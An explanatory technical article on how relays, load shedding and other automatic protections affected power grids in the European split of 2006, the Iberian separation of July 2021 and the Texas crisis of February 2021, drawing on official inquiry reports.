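# Automatic actions that rescued or worsened power grids in major disturbances, and what they imply for learned controllers

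## What acts automatically when a power grid starts to fail?

A power grid is a network of generators, transmission lines and local distribution lines that delivers electricity as the generators produce it. Large failures are rare, but one can spread across several states or countries in minutes, and its decisive stage may last a few seconds. Control-room staff cannot diagnose a fault and agree on a response in that time, so utilities rely on relays and other automatic devices to act first. These devices kept most customers supplied in some disturbances, but in others they disconnected working lines and generators and enlarged the blackout. Researchers are now training controllers by machine learning to do the same work, and these past disturbances are the main evidence of what fast action without human approval does to a grid.

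### Frequency and the balance of power

A grid's wires store no useful amount of energy, so generation has to match load (the power that customers draw) at every moment. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on the 2003 North American blackout, lists this balance first among the seven concepts behind the continent's reliability standards.

Any imbalance between generation and demand changes the grid's frequency. Alternating current completes 50 cycles per second in Europe and 60 in North America, and the speed of the large generators sets this frequency. Electromagnetic forces hold the generators in step, so they speed up and slow down almost as one machine. If a power station fails, customers' equipment keeps drawing the same power for a moment. The missing energy comes from the rotation of the remaining machines, so they slow down and the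 frequency falls. A surplus of generation speeds them up and raises the frequency.

How fast the frequency falls depends on inertia, the energy stored in the spinning machines. Engineers express it as an inertia constant, H: the number of seconds for which a machine could deliver its full rated output from its rotation alone. Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, put typical power plants between 2 and 7 seconds, with hydro plants at the low end and gas plants at the high end. The initial rate of change of frequency is then

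rate = f₀ × ΔP / (2H)

where f₀ is the nominal frequency and ΔP is the deficit as a fraction of the capacity of the machines still running. The 2 is there because rotational energy varies with the square of speed, so a machine that gives up 2% of its energy loses only about 1% of its speed.

In a 50 Hz system with a 10% deficit and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the deficit consumes 2.5% of the stored energy each second, which slows the machines by 1.25%. The frequency therefore falls at 0.625 Hz per second. If nothing responds, it takes 1.6 seconds to reach 49 Hz, where automatic load shedding begins in continental Europe.

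Real grids come close to these figures. When Spain and Portugal separated from the rest of the continent in July 2021, the frequency in the separated region fell at an estimated 0.6 Hz per second, and the rate reached 1.03 Hz per second at one location, according to *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 24 July 2021*, the technical report by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. Generators in different places briefly swing against each other, so two relays in the same grid can measure quite different rates at once.

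The formula gives only the initial rate at which frequency falls. Many motors draw less power as they slow, and Denholm and colleagues cite a typical estimate that a 1% drop in frequency reduces load by 1% to 2%. In their example, a 30,000 MW system loses one of its thirty equal plants, and this reduction in load adds about 0.4 seconds to the roughly two seconds available before load shedding. The size of the grid has a larger effect. If the grid doubles while its largest plant stays the same, frequency falls half as fast when that plant is lost.

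The amount of inertia also changes from hour to hour, because it depends on which machines are running. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by the US energy regulator (FERC) and the body that writes North American reliability standards (NERC), compares two generator failures. One removed 890 MW when load was about 49,200 MW, and the other removed 837 MW when load was about 23,700 MW. The frequency fell more than twice as fast after the second failure, even though the loss was slightly smaller.

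### Voltage can fail separately

A grid also needs reactive power to hold its voltage. This power flows back and forth between generators and the magnetic and electric fields of lines, motors and transformers. It does no net work for the customer, but without enough of it the voltage sags. Generators supply it, and so do capacitor banks, simpler devices that switch on in fixed blocks.

Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage depends on local conditions because reactive power does not travel far. For example, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that by 16:00 on the day of the 2003 blackout, the area around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio, had used up its reactive reserves. Neighbouring areas still had plenty, but those reserves could not help Cleveland and Akron.

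Voltage collapse tends to develop over tens of seconds or minutes. Normally, holding a point in the grid at a lower voltage takes less reactive power. Below a critical voltage, however, each further drop increases the reactive power needed, which lowers the voltage again. Operators cannot judge the danger from the voltage reading alone, because on a heavily loaded system the critical voltage can be above 95% of nominal, which they traditionally regarded as normal. Some relays shed load or trip generators when the voltage falls too low.

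Excessive voltage is also dangerous because it can break down insulation and cause electric arcs. One minute after the Iberian separation of July 2021, ENTSO-E recorded 451.2 kV in the 400 kV network of northern Spain. A device that measures only frequency does not protect against voltage that is too low or too high.

### The automatic actions, from fast to slow

Protective relays act first. Each one measures current, voltage or frequency at one place and opens a circuit breaker when the measurement crosses a limit, often within a tenth of a second of a short circuit. Most protect a particular piece of equipment and the people near it. For example, a relay may disconnect an overloaded line because the line heats up, stretches and sags towards the trees below. Another may disconnect a steam turbine that is running too slowly, because the resulting vibration can damage its blades.

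Disconnecting a line or generator can strain the rest of the grid. Electricity divides among all paths according to their impedance, so when a relay opens a loaded line, the power shifts at once to the parallel lines and may overload them. When a relay disconnects a generator because the frequency is low, the shortage of generation grows and the frequency falls faster. Either event can start a cascade, a sequence of disconnections in which each helps cause the next.

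The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, described a small example in its *Underfrequency Load Shedding 2006 Assessment and Review* (2006). On May 15, 2003, two nuclear units with a combined output of about 2,300 MW tripped. Within three seconds, two more units tripped, removing another 1,000 MW, and the total loss eventually reached about 3,900 MW. ERCOT traced most of the later trips to wrong relay or control settings.

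Remedial action schemes are almost as fast. Each one takes an action that engineers planned in advance for a particular event. The Finnish nuclear reactor Olkiluoto 3 produces up to 1,600 MW, more than the Nordic grid's reserves are sized to replace. A scheme therefore disconnects 300 MW of load whenever the reactor trips, which reduces the net loss to 1,300 MW, according to the Nordic Analysis Group's *Requirements for Minimum Inertia in the Nordic Power System* (2025). The trip itself triggers the scheme, so the frequency doesn't have to fall first. The scheme protects the whole grid by disconnecting a few chosen customers, but it does nothing about events its designers didn't include.

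Out-of-step protection acts when generators no longer turn together. The power that flows between two regions grows with the angle between their rotating machines until the angle reaches about 90 degrees. Beyond that point, a wider angle carries less power, the link can no longer pull the machines back, and violent surges follow. Out-of-step relays detect this and open the lines between the regions. This protects machines on both sides and leaves islands, parts of the grid that must each balance their own generation and load. The location of the split determines which island is short of generation. Bialek's *Why has it happened again?* reports that when line trips split the European grid into three in November 2006, the western part was short of generation by 8.9 GW and its frequency fell to about 49 Hz, while the north-eastern part had a 10 GW surplus and its frequency rose to about 51.4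 Hz.

Governors act over seconds. A governor measures the speed of its own generator and opens a steam or water valve when the speed drops. This helps the whole grid, but only if the plant is running below full output. Valves and turbines are also slow. FERC and NERC put the typical delay before conventional generators begin to respond at about 3.5 seconds. By then, the frequency in the worked example would have been below 49 Hz for almost two seconds.

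When inertia is low, a grid needs more governor response to make up for that delay. FERC and NERC modelled the loss of 2,750 MW at three levels of load to find how much governor response would keep the frequency from falling below the same minimum. The grid needed 1,300 MW at the highest load, 2,500 MW at 35 GW of load and 4,700 MW at 17 GW. The last figure is far more than the grid had lost, because only part of the response could arrive in the 3.6 seconds available. Batteries and other equipment with electronic converters can react much sooner. When the Nordic Analysis Group simulated the loss of 1,450 MW on a Nordic grid with very low inertia, about 300 MW of fast reserve kept the frequency above 49.0 Hz, but an extra 600 MW of ordinary reserve did not.

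Automatic load shedding is the backstop when governors and reserves fall short. North American utilities adopted it widely after the blackout of 1965. It is called under-frequency load shedding there and low-frequency demand disconnection in Europe. Relays in local substations measure the frequency and cut off blocks of customers in preset steps as it falls. They do this without communicating with one another or with a control room. Each relay acts quickly, but only once the frequency has fallen to its set value.

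Three load-shedding plans show the usual pattern. ENTSO-E reports the Portuguese and Spanish plans as of July 2021, and ERCOT reports the Texan plan as of 2006. Each cell gives the frequency that triggers a step and the share of load the step disconnects.

| Step | Portugal (50 Hz) | Spain (50 Hz) | Texas (60 Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 Hz, 6.7% | 49.0 Hz, 10% | 59.3 Hz, 5% |
| 2 | 48.8 Hz, 6.6% | 48.7 Hz, 10% | 58.9 Hz, 10% |
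| 3 | 48.6 Hz, 6.9% | 48.4 Hz, 15% | 58.5 Hz, 10% |
| 4 | 48.4 Hz, 6.6% | 48.0 Hz, 15% | |
| 5 | 48.2 Hz, 6.4% | | |
| 6 | 48.0 Hz, 9.7% | | |
| Total | 43% | 50% | 25% |

Less disruptive cuts come before these. Portugal's plan disconnects the pumps at its hydroelectric storage plants between 49.8 and 49.3 Hz. At 49.2 Hz it disconnects factories that are paid to accept that risk, and households lose supply only after that.

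The steps exist because no relay can measure the size of the deficit directly. One large block might remove too much load and send the frequency too high, which would trip generators in turn. Apply the Portuguese steps to the earlier example of a 10% deficit. The first step, at 49.0 Hz, leaves a deficit of about 3.3%, and the fall slows from 0.6 to about 0.2 Hz per second. Roughly a second later the frequency reaches 48.8 Hz. The second step then turns the deficit into a small surplus and the frequency starts to recover. (The sum leaves out governors, the response of the load and the delay of the relays.)

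With a 40% deficit, the frequency would fall at 2.5 Hz per second and pass from one step to the next in 0.08 seconds. Relays and breakers need about that long, or longer, to act, so the frequency would reach later steps before the scheme had finished the earlier ones. Every scheme has a design range, the set of disturbances its designers assumed and tested it against. For North America, NERC's *PRC-006-5* requires planners to show in simulation that their scheme can handle an island whose generation falls short of its load by up to 25%. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) prescribes the steps. In continental Europe, shedding must start at 49 Hz with 5% of national load and reach 45% at 48 Hz, in at least six steps of no more than 10% each. Ireland's much smaller grid must be able to shed 60% by 48.5 Hz.

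The schemes change as engineers find gaps. Spain was replacing its four large steps with six smaller ones when the 2021 separation happened. In Texas, ERCOT listed five set points in April 2026, covering the same range and the same total of 25%. It also listed optional slow stages at 59.5 Hz, which cut small amounts of load after 90, 120 and 150 seconds. These are meant for cases where the frequency stops falling but does not recover.

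Central control acts last. Over tens of seconds to minutes, a computer in the control room measures the frequency of the whole area and sends new output targets to selected plants. As a backup, operators can start more plants or order manual load shedding. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) authorizes them to cut off customers in real time and directs them to order further cuts if automatic load shedding has already occurred in Texas. Only this layer has a view of the whole grid. In Europe, it is part of the system defence plan, the full set of automatic and manual measures meant to stop a disturbance from becoming a blackout.

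### When an action counts as a rescue

An automatic action counts as a rescue if it probably left more load supplied than would have stayed supplied in the same disturbance without it, and as a worsening if it probably left less. A scheme that deliberately blacks out a tenth of a country can therefore be a rescue, if more load would have been lost without it.

Official statistics often do not measure whether load shedding was wise. For example, ENTSO-E put the 2021 separation in the second-highest class of Europe's incident scale because Spain and Portugal each lost more than 10% of their load. The scale is a sensible way to decide which disturbances to investigate, but it treats load that relays shed to stop the fall in frequency the same as load lost in a collapse.

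A device can work correctly and still make a disturbance worse. ENTSO-E found that every line relay in that separation acted according to its settings, but it also identified one of those trips, on an overloaded line in France, as the point of no return.

It is hard to estimate what would have happened under different actions, and inquiries do it with recorded data and simulation. Some people blamed the 2003 blackout on long-distance power trading across Ohio, so the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated the effect of cancelling every outside trade. This would have reduced the flow on the line that mattered most at 15:42 by 59 MW, or 4%. Only cutting load in the Cleveland-Akron area could have relieved the local lines and supported the voltage. This evidence is strong because the line flows were recorded and the calculation is simple.

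The Texas event of May 2003 is harder to judge. About 650 MW of contracted industrial load tripped at 59.7 Hz. The first step of automatic load shedding then removed about 1,550 MW at 59.3 Hz, and the frequency stopped falling at 59.28 Hz. If that step was the planned 5% of load, more than nine-tenths of the state's load stayed on. ERCOT concluded that the scheme had worked as designed. But the frequency fell only 0.02 Hz below the shedding threshold, and governors might conceivably have stopped the fall slightly lower without cutting off ordinary customers.

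ERCOT's modelling makes that less likely. Its standard simulation failed to predict how far the frequency would fall, partly because its modelled governors opened fully for a 5% drop in frequency. The recorded response was closer to what a 17% setting would give, which is less than a third as strong. Governors that weak would have had difficulty replacing another 1,550 MW, so the load shedding probably rescued the grid. The event was also a mild test of load shedding, since the second and third steps never had to operate.

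## How did automatic load shedding save the European grid in 2006 and the Iberian grid in July 2021?

In the Texas event of 2003, one step of load shedding was enough. On 4 November 2006, the western part of continental Europe lost almost 20,000 MW of supply, more than half of it because its own generators disconnected. Relays then disconnected about 16,000 MW of customer load, and the grid did not collapse. In July 2021, Spain and Portugal lost their links to the rest of Europe, and relays shed load again. Load shedding probably rescued the grid both times, though other automatic devices made each rescue harder.

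### 4 November 2006: how the grid split

The fullest account of the 2006 disturbance is the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, the association that then represented continental Europe's grid operators. The disturbance began when a German shipyard asked the grid operator E.ON Netz to switch off a double-circuit 380 kV line so that a ship, the Norwegian Pearl, could travel down the river Ems to the North Sea. E.ON and the neighbouring operators had checked this plan for 01:00 on 5 November. The shipyard then asked to move the time to 22:00 on 4 November, and E.ON didn't tell the neighbouring operators about the change until 19:00 that evening.

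E.ON switched off the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39. Its staff had judged from experience, without a calculation, that the grid would still meet the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to withstand the loss of any single line or generator. UCTE's later simulations showed that the grid did not meet the rule.

Over 600 MW of the diverted power moved to a line between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf. E.ON ran one end of this line, where the relay would trip at 3,000 A, and another company, RWE, ran the other end, where the relay would trip at 2,100 A. E.ON said its dispatchers did not know the lower figure, although RWE said it had supplied it. At 22:08, with the current above RWE's warning level of 1,795 A, RWE telephoned E.ON to ask for urgent action. At 22:10:11, E.ON's staff joined two busbars (the heavy conductors to which a substation's lines connect), expecting to reduce the current by about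 80 A. Later simulations indicated that this increased the current by 67 A. RWE's relay opened the line two seconds after the busbars were joined.

Overloads then tripped one line after another. By 22:10:28 the voltage in central Germany had dropped so far that relays there reacted as they would to a short circuit, and they opened the remaining lines to the south. The grid was in three pieces about 16 seconds after the first trip. UCTE gives these figures for the three areas:

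| | West | North-east | South-east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation before the split | 182,700 MW | 62,300 MW | 29,100 MW |
| Imbalance at the split | 8,940 MW short | over 10,000 MW surplus | about 770 MW short |
| Extreme frequency | about 49.0 Hz | about 51.4 Hz | 49.79 Hz |
| Fast governor reserve | 2,050 MW | 700 MW | 250 MW |
| Customers cut off | 16,061 MW by relays, 663 MW by operators | none | none |
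| Pumps cut off | 1,566 MW | none | none |
| Generation disconnected | 10,909 MW | about 6,200 MW of wind | 210 MW |

The south-east had a small deficit, and its frequency stayed well above the first load-shedding threshold. Governors, a little extra hydro output and the normal evening fall in demand brought the frequency back to 50 Hz.

### The western area

In the west, frequency fell at up to 0.15 Hz per second and neared 49 Hz in about eight seconds. The governors' reserve covered less than a quarter of the deficit. Relays began disconnecting pumps at storage plants at 49.5 Hz and customers at around 49 Hz, and the frequency stopped falling 11 seconds after the split. More than 15 million households lost supply. Each operator had its own plan, so the share of load cut ranged from 0.1% to 19%.

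Relays and operators together disconnected about 18,300 MW of customers and pumps, twice the original deficit. They had to cut more than that deficit because generators also disconnected as the frequency fell. Most of these were wind farms and small combined heat and power plants on local networks, which were often required to stay connected only down to 49.5 Hz. About 60% of the wind generation and 30% of the combined heat and power tripped, but only one large unit on the transmission network did, of about 700 MW.

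The west lost 8,940 MW of imports and 10,909 MW of generation, about 19,850 MW in all. Load shedding and governors together offset about 20,340 MW, close to the amount lost. The frequency also suggests that the relays did not cut far too much load, since it would then have risen past 50 Hz. It recovered only to 49.2 Hz at first, then fell by 0.2 Hz as the reserves ran out. Operators started 16,800 MW of generation, mostly hydro, and restored normal frequency at about 22:25. Some local network companies delayed the recovery by starting to reconnect customers without knowing the state of the wider grid.

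The generator trips made the customer outages much larger. If the small generators had stayed connected, the governors and pumps would have covered about 3,600 MW of the original deficit, and customers would have had to lose at most 5,300 MW, a third of what they actually lost.

Without load shedding, the same generator losses would have left the west short by about 17,800 MW, or 9% of its load, with only the governors to offset them. Load falls with frequency, and at the rates that Denholm and colleagues cite, the frequency would have settled between 45.4 and 47.7 Hz. Large power stations had to stay connected only down to 47.5 Hz, so the best case leaves a margin of 0.2 Hz and the worst case is a general collapse.

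This calculation is rough because some of the generators in the total tripped after the first seconds, and a few governors may have delivered more than their reserve. However, a lower frequency would probably have tripped more generators. Operators had enough spare generation to fill the gap, but they needed minutes to start it. UCTE, which concluded that the countermeasures prevented a Europe-wide blackout, is the association of the companies that ran the grid, but the recorded quantities strongly support its conclusion for the western area.

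### Wind farms in the north-east

The north-east instead had a surplus of about 17% of its generation, and its frequency rose to 51.4 Hz, just below the 51.5 Hz at which large plants no longer had to stay connected. Wind farms in northern Germany and Austria tripped because their protection did not tolerate such a high frequency. This removed about 6,200 MW, and the frequency dropped back to about 50.3 Hz. Trips like these, which deepened the shortage in the west, were the main reason the north-east did not lose control in the first seconds.

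The wind farms then reconnected automatically, as their controls were set to do once the local voltage and frequency were within the permitted range, which included 50.3 Hz. Neither the transmission operators nor the local network companies could control this. From 22:13 the frequency rose again, reaching 50.45 Hz at 22:28.

Polish and Czech operators reduced the output of their thermal plants to compensate. Many German thermal plants were already near their minimum output and could cut little more. As generation rose in northern Germany and fell in Poland and the Czech Republic, the power flowing into those two countries climbed steadily. By 22:35 one Polish line was carrying 120% of its limit and a Czech line 140%. Polish operators had already switched off a transformer loaded to 147%.

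UCTE considered a further split a real danger at that point. Operators relieved the worst overloads for a few minutes by moving generation and starting pumps. Reconnecting with the west at 22:47 ended the problem, but it took several attempts. E.ON's automatic switching devices would close a line when the frequencies at its two ends differed by up to 0.5 Hz, but lines closed at a difference of about 0.3 Hz tripped again almost at once. One attempt also tripped two transformers and another line.

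There is good evidence that the automatic reconnection made the disturbance worse, because flows inside the north-east were acceptable just after the split and deteriorated as the wind output returned. No customers lost supply as a result, but a second split could have cut off many.

A smaller error occurred in North Africa, where an automatic scheme cut off customers during a surplus of generation. Morocco's link to Spain tripped at 49.5 Hz, and its link to Algeria tripped soon afterwards. This left Algeria and Tunisia with too much generation, and their frequency rose to 50.16 Hz. The surplus pushed the flow on a line into Tunisia above the 150 MW limit of a remedial action scheme, which disconnected 31 MW of Tunisian demand. The scheme measured the flow on that one line, which in this case was a poor guide to whether Tunisia was short of power.

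### 24 July 2021: a fire under two lines

The Iberian separation began with a fire near Moux in southern France at about 13:30. Two parallel 400 kV circuits, one of the main routes for power from France to Spain, ran through the area. Firefighters would normally have asked the French operator, RTE, to switch the circuits off. That day the request never reached RTE, so its staff didn't prepare to lose both.

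According to ENTSO-E's technical report, the fire caused a short circuit that tripped the first circuit at 16:33:12. RTE and its Spanish counterpart, REE, agreed at 16:34 to cut the flow into Spain from 2,500 MW to 1,200 MW. This was a sensible remedy, but power stations usually need about ten minutes to carry out such a change. The second circuit tripped at 16:35:23, and the power it had carried moved to the lines near the Atlantic coast.

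One of these, between Argia and Cantegrit, was now carrying about 3,000 A against a permanent limit of 2,050 A. Its overload relay, set to allow one minute at that level, opened the line at 16:36:37. The generators on the two sides of the border fell out of step, and out-of-step protection opened the last link between the two grids about four seconds later.

It is less clear whether the overload relay did harm. The grid had stayed stable for over a minute before that trip, and a longer delay might have given the power stations time to respond. However, recordings from the border already showed the pattern of a voltage collapse, and the relay protected people and property beneath an overheating line. A longer delay could have damaged the line and still ended in the same separation.

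The frequency in the rest of the continent rose to only 50.06 Hz, according to ENTSO-E's *Outage of French-Spanish interconnection on 24 July 2021 update* (2021). Spain and Portugal had lost about 7% of their supply, and the frequency in the middle of the peninsula fell to 48.681 Hz.

### Planned and actual load shedding in Iberia

ENTSO-E reports how much load each measure should have removed and how much it actually removed. The shares are of each country's total load, except in the last row.

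| Measure | Trigger | Planned or available | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps, Spain | 49.5 and 49.3 Hz | 1,995 MW | 1,995 MW |
| Pumps, Portugal | 49.8 to 49.3 Hz | 422 MW | 307 MW |
| Contracted factories, Portugal | 49.2 Hz | about 600 MW | 394 MW |
| Customers, Spain, step 1 | 49.0 Hz | 10% | 5.2% (1,574 MW) |
| Customers, Spain, step 2 | 48.7 Hz | 10% | 6.6% (1,987 MW) |
| Customers, Portugal, step 1 | 49.0 Hz | 6.7% | 8.2% (424 MW) |
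| Customers, Portugal, step 2 | 48.8 Hz | 6.6% | 5.0% (256 MW) |
| Customers, French border area | 49.0 Hz | not given | 65 MW of 364 MW |

The last row is included because a corner of France stayed connected to Spain after the split. Another 172 MW of Portuguese load separated along with the industrial generators that supplied it, bringing the total for customers in the three countries to 4,872 MW.

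Portugal's two steps together came within 0.1 percentage points of the plan, but its other measures did less well. One pump at the Alqueva plant, drawing 115 MW, should have tripped at 49.6 Hz but did not, and the factories cut their load by about two-thirds of what their contracts allowed.

Spain's shortfall was much larger. Its first step removed only about half of the planned 10%. Removing the full share would have disconnected another 1,430 MW at 49.0 Hz, and the frequency might well have stopped falling before it reached the second step. Some mismatch is normal, because engineers assign feeders (the local lines that supply groups of customers) to each step in advance, and the load on a feeder changes through the day. The second step may also have fallen short because the frequency barely dropped low enough to trigger it. At the measuring point in central Spain, it was below 48.7 Hz for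 only 0.52 seconds, and by less than 0.02 Hz, so relays elsewhere may never have registered a value low enough to trip.

Load shedding nevertheless worked, because it did not depend on every step shedding exactly as much load as planned. Spain still had two unused steps of 15% each, and Portugal had four. A scheme with a single large step at 49.0 Hz would have had no further steps to make up for a 50% shortfall.

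### The generators that disconnected

Lost generation again made the deficit larger. Spain and Portugal lost 3,764 MW of generation according to ENTSO-E's summary, or about 3,689 MW according to the sum of its national tables. Both figures exceed the power the peninsula had been importing from France.

Portugal lost 1,015 MW of generation, more than the load it shed in its two steps of customer disconnection. Of this generation, 743 MW was set to disconnect without delay when frequency fell to a threshold of 49.5 Hz or higher, so much of the loss probably came before relays cut off the first customers. The distribution company's relays disconnected about 780 MW. Load shedding disconnected another 110 MW, because a relay that opens a feeder also disconnects any generators on it.

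*Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), a summary by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, says that the defence plans worked properly. Its main technical warning is about generators on distribution networks, a problem that extends well beyond this event.

In Spain the largest identified cause was high voltage, which disconnected 1,074 MW. In the minute before the separation, the voltage near the border had been too low, so Spanish operators and automatic devices disconnected twelve reactors, coils that absorb reactive power and so hold voltage down. The reactors were still off when the grid split. The split ended the cross-border flows that had pulled the voltage down, and load shedding reduced the load on the lines further. A minute later the voltage at Hernani, near the French border, reached 451.2 kV.

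Load shedding had therefore stopped the fall in frequency but helped cause overvoltage, which the Iberian grid withstood in July 2021. ENTSO-E (2026) found that overvoltage in April 2025 disconnected so many generators that Spain and Portugal blacked out despite their defence plans.

Another automatic system made a smaller mistake during the recovery. Spain's central control computer normally adjusts power stations to keep both the frequency and the exchange with France on target. At 16:36:44 it correctly switched to controlling frequency alone. At 16:39:09 it switched back, although the peninsula was still separate and its frequency was still about 0.25 Hz low. One line to the French border area was still in service, so the software did not detect the separation. It signalled power stations to reduce output for the next three minutes, until operators manually set the scheduled exchange to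 zero. They reconnected the peninsula to France at 17:09.

### Would Iberia have collapsed without load shedding?

For July 2021, the change in frequency over time can be estimated as well as the final balance. ENTSO-E fitted a simple model to the recorded frequency, using a load of 35.4 GW, an inertia constant of 4 seconds and a 2% fall in load for every hertz the frequency drops. The model removes the lost imports in two steps, 1,000 MW at the third line trip and another 1,500 MW 1.6 seconds later. When the model included the pumps, customers and generators that disconnected, its frequency curve closely matched the measured one.

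Without all of those disconnections, leaving only the lost imports and the roughly 435 MW supplied by governors, a calculation shows the frequency falling past 47.5 Hz between 11 and 16 seconds after the third line trip, depending on how fast the governors act, and heading for about 47.1 Hz. The calculation optimistically assumes that every generator stays connected. Its early part is realistic, since it puts the crossing of 49.5 Hz within about a tenth of a second of the recorded time. Disconnecting both pumps and customers almost certainly prevented a blackout of the peninsula.

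It is harder to say whether customers had to lose supply. The pumps that tripped had been drawing 2,302 MW, nearly as much as the lost imports. Together, the pumps, factories and governors could have covered the whole loss if no generators had disconnected.

However, generators did disconnect. Subtracting the pumps, factories and governors from everything the peninsula lost leaves a deficit of about 3,060 MW. Load shedding caused part of this deficit by contributing to the overvoltage. Excluding all the Spanish generation that tripped on high voltage reduces the deficit to about 2,000 MW, which would still have taken the frequency to about 47.2 Hz.

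The case for cutting off ordinary customers is weaker than the case for the defence plan as a whole, because a further 976 MW of Spanish generation disconnected for unknown reasons. If load shedding caused those trips as well, the deficit without it would have been only about 1,000 MW, and the frequency might have settled near 48.6 Hz with those customers still connected. That would have taken a good deal of luck, since 48.6 Hz is low enough to trip more generators, so cutting them off was probably necessary.

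### The milder split of 8 January 2021

Six months before the Iberian separation, continental Europe had split in two with very little loss of supply. An overload relay in the Croatian substation of Ernestinovo opened a connection between two busbars, and the resulting cascade cut a flow of 5,800 MW from the south-east to the north-west. ICS Investigation Expert Panel's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021), an inquiry by grid operators and regulators, reports that the frequency fell to 49.74 Hz in the north-west and rose to 50.6 Hz in the south-east. Automatic schemes cut off about 1,300 MW of industrial load in France and 400 MW in Italy, under contracts that allowed this, and links from the Nordic countries and Great Britain supplied up to 595 MW more. In Turkey, a remedial action scheme tripped 975 MW of generation, which the panel credits with preventing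 a local blackout. About 5,200 MW of generation disconnected elsewhere, even though the frequency never left the range of 49 to 51 Hz. The industrial cuts helped, but the grid would probably have avoided collapse without them. If the fall in frequency is roughly proportional to the uncovered deficit, the north-west would have reached about 49.6 Hz, still above the 49.0 Hz at which ordinary customers start to lose supply. This estimate ignores where and when the generators disconnected, so it is much less certain than the estimates for 2006 and July 2021, but the margin above 49.0 Hz is wide.

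## Did relays or operators save the Texas grid in February 2021?

In both European rescues, the frequency fell too fast for anyone to intervene, so relays had to cut off customers. In Texas on 15 February 2021, the frequency fell about a thousand times more slowly than in Iberia five months later, so operators had time to act. They ordered 10,500 MW of manual load shedding. Automatic load shedding, which often gets the credit for saving the Texas grid, cut off only about 276 MW. Relays that protect generators came within five minutes of disconnecting about 17,000 MW of supply.

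### From 1:07 to 2:02 a.m.

Texas has no synchronous link to the neighbouring grids, so its own generators and reserves must hold its frequency. A severe winter storm had raised demand for heating, frozen power stations and interrupted their fuel supply. *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (King, Rhodes and colleagues, 2021) reports that the gas-fired capacity out of service rose from 12,000 MW at noon on 14 February to 25,000 MW a day later.

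As reserves ran low, operators turned to industrial customers that ERCOT pays to be ready to disconnect. Relays disconnect these customers at 59.7 Hz, as they did in May 2003, but ERCOT can also order them off earlier. According to FERC and NERC, ERCOT began preparing them at 1:07 a.m., when the frequency was about 59.87 Hz, and ordered them off at 1:11. Load fell by 423 MW, and by 1:16 the frequency was back in its normal range.

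Calling on these customers early cut the load that the 59.7 Hz relays could still trip automatically from 907 MW to 391 MW. About half an hour later, the frequency fell below 59.7 Hz. FERC and NERC's chronology gives no figure for how much load tripped at that point. King and colleagues put the largest reduction from these customers on 15 February at over 1,400 MW, but that figure covers the whole day and doesn't separate relay trips from instructed reductions.

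Generators kept failing, and the governors on the remaining ones had little spare output to offer. At 1:18 the loss of a single unit producing 133 MW lowered the frequency by 0.031 Hz. ERCOT ordered the first manual load shedding two minutes later. FERC and NERC give this sequence:

| Time | Frequency | Manual load shedding ordered so far | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 59.944 Hz | 1,000 MW | First order |
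| 1:26 | 60.001 Hz | 1,000 MW | Frequency recovers |
| 1:45 | 59.820 Hz | 2,000 MW | Over 1,500 MW of generation has failed since 1:35 |
| 1:50 | 59.496 Hz | 5,000 MW | Another 1,712 MW has failed since 1:44 |
| 1:51 | below 59.4 Hz | 5,000 MW | Generator timers start |
| 1:54 | 59.304 Hz | 5,000 MW | Lowest point; relays cut off about 276 MW |
| 1:55 | 59.306 Hz | 8,500 MW | Frequency passes 59.4 Hz within the minute |
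| 1:57 | 59.689 Hz | 8,500 MW | Another 1,165 MW starts to fail |
| 2:02 | above 60 Hz | 10,500 MW | Last order, given at 2:00, is still taking effect |

ERCOT doesn't disconnect customers itself. It orders a total amount of load to be shed, and each transmission utility cuts a fixed share on circuits it chooses. This takes minutes. The order for 3,000 MW went out at 1:50, but the frequency kept falling until 1:54. Manual load shedding would have been too slow to help in Iberia, but in Texas the generators failed one after another, and the frequency took 19 minutes to fall by 0.67 Hz.

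Operators could perhaps have acted sooner. They waited 25 minutes between the first and second orders, and their reserves fell from 1,694 MW to 1,267 MW in the last ten. A larger cut at about 1:40 might have kept the frequency above 59.4 Hz, although they had just seen a 1,000 MW cut restore it to normal.

### Why relays cut off any load at all

The recorded frequency never reached 59.3 Hz, where the first general step of load shedding begins. Some relays tripped anyway because their measurements are accurate only to within about 0.01 Hz. King and colleagues found that five large utilities lost roughly 200 MW of load on two to three dozen circuits this way. The utility Oncor lost 12 local lines carrying 69 MW, according to *Questions and Answers Addressing Resilience of Texas Electrical Grid and Beyond* (2021), a set of written answers by industry panellists. Oncor disconnected other lines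 in their place and soon reconnected the 12 so that their relays could operate again.

The 276 MW was less than 3% of all the load that relays and operators cut, but it was cut when the frequency was lowest and may have helped the frequency recover. It was about 0.45% of the load on the grid. Given how load usually varies with frequency, cutting that much would by itself raise the frequency by 0.13 to 0.27 Hz if generation stayed constant. More generators were failing, so the real effect was probably smaller. Without these early trips, the frequency might have dropped another 0.004 Hz and triggered the rest of the first step.

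### The gap between 59.4 and 59.3 Hz

ERCOT's rules required generators to stay connected as long as the frequency was above 59.4 Hz. Between 58.4 and 59.4 Hz, their relays could disconnect them after nine minutes, because low frequency can damage turbine blades. Automatic load shedding, meant to raise the frequency, was set to start only when it fell to 59.3 Hz.

This gap hardly matters after a sudden loss of supply, because a frequency falling as fast as the Iberian grid's did would cross 0.1 Hz in less than a fifth of a second. On 15 February, however, the frequency stayed in the gap for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. The generator timers were running, but the frequency was still too high to trigger most of the load-shedding relays. ERCOT's often-quoted statement that the grid was 4 minutes and 37 seconds from collapse refers to the time left on those timers.

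FERC and NERC estimate that about 17,000 MW of generation, or 28% of output at 1:54, would have tripped at nine minutes, potentially blacking out the whole ERCOT grid. The three steps of load shedding were designed to cut 25% of load, or about 15,400 MW, so they would not have covered the loss even if they had worked perfectly.

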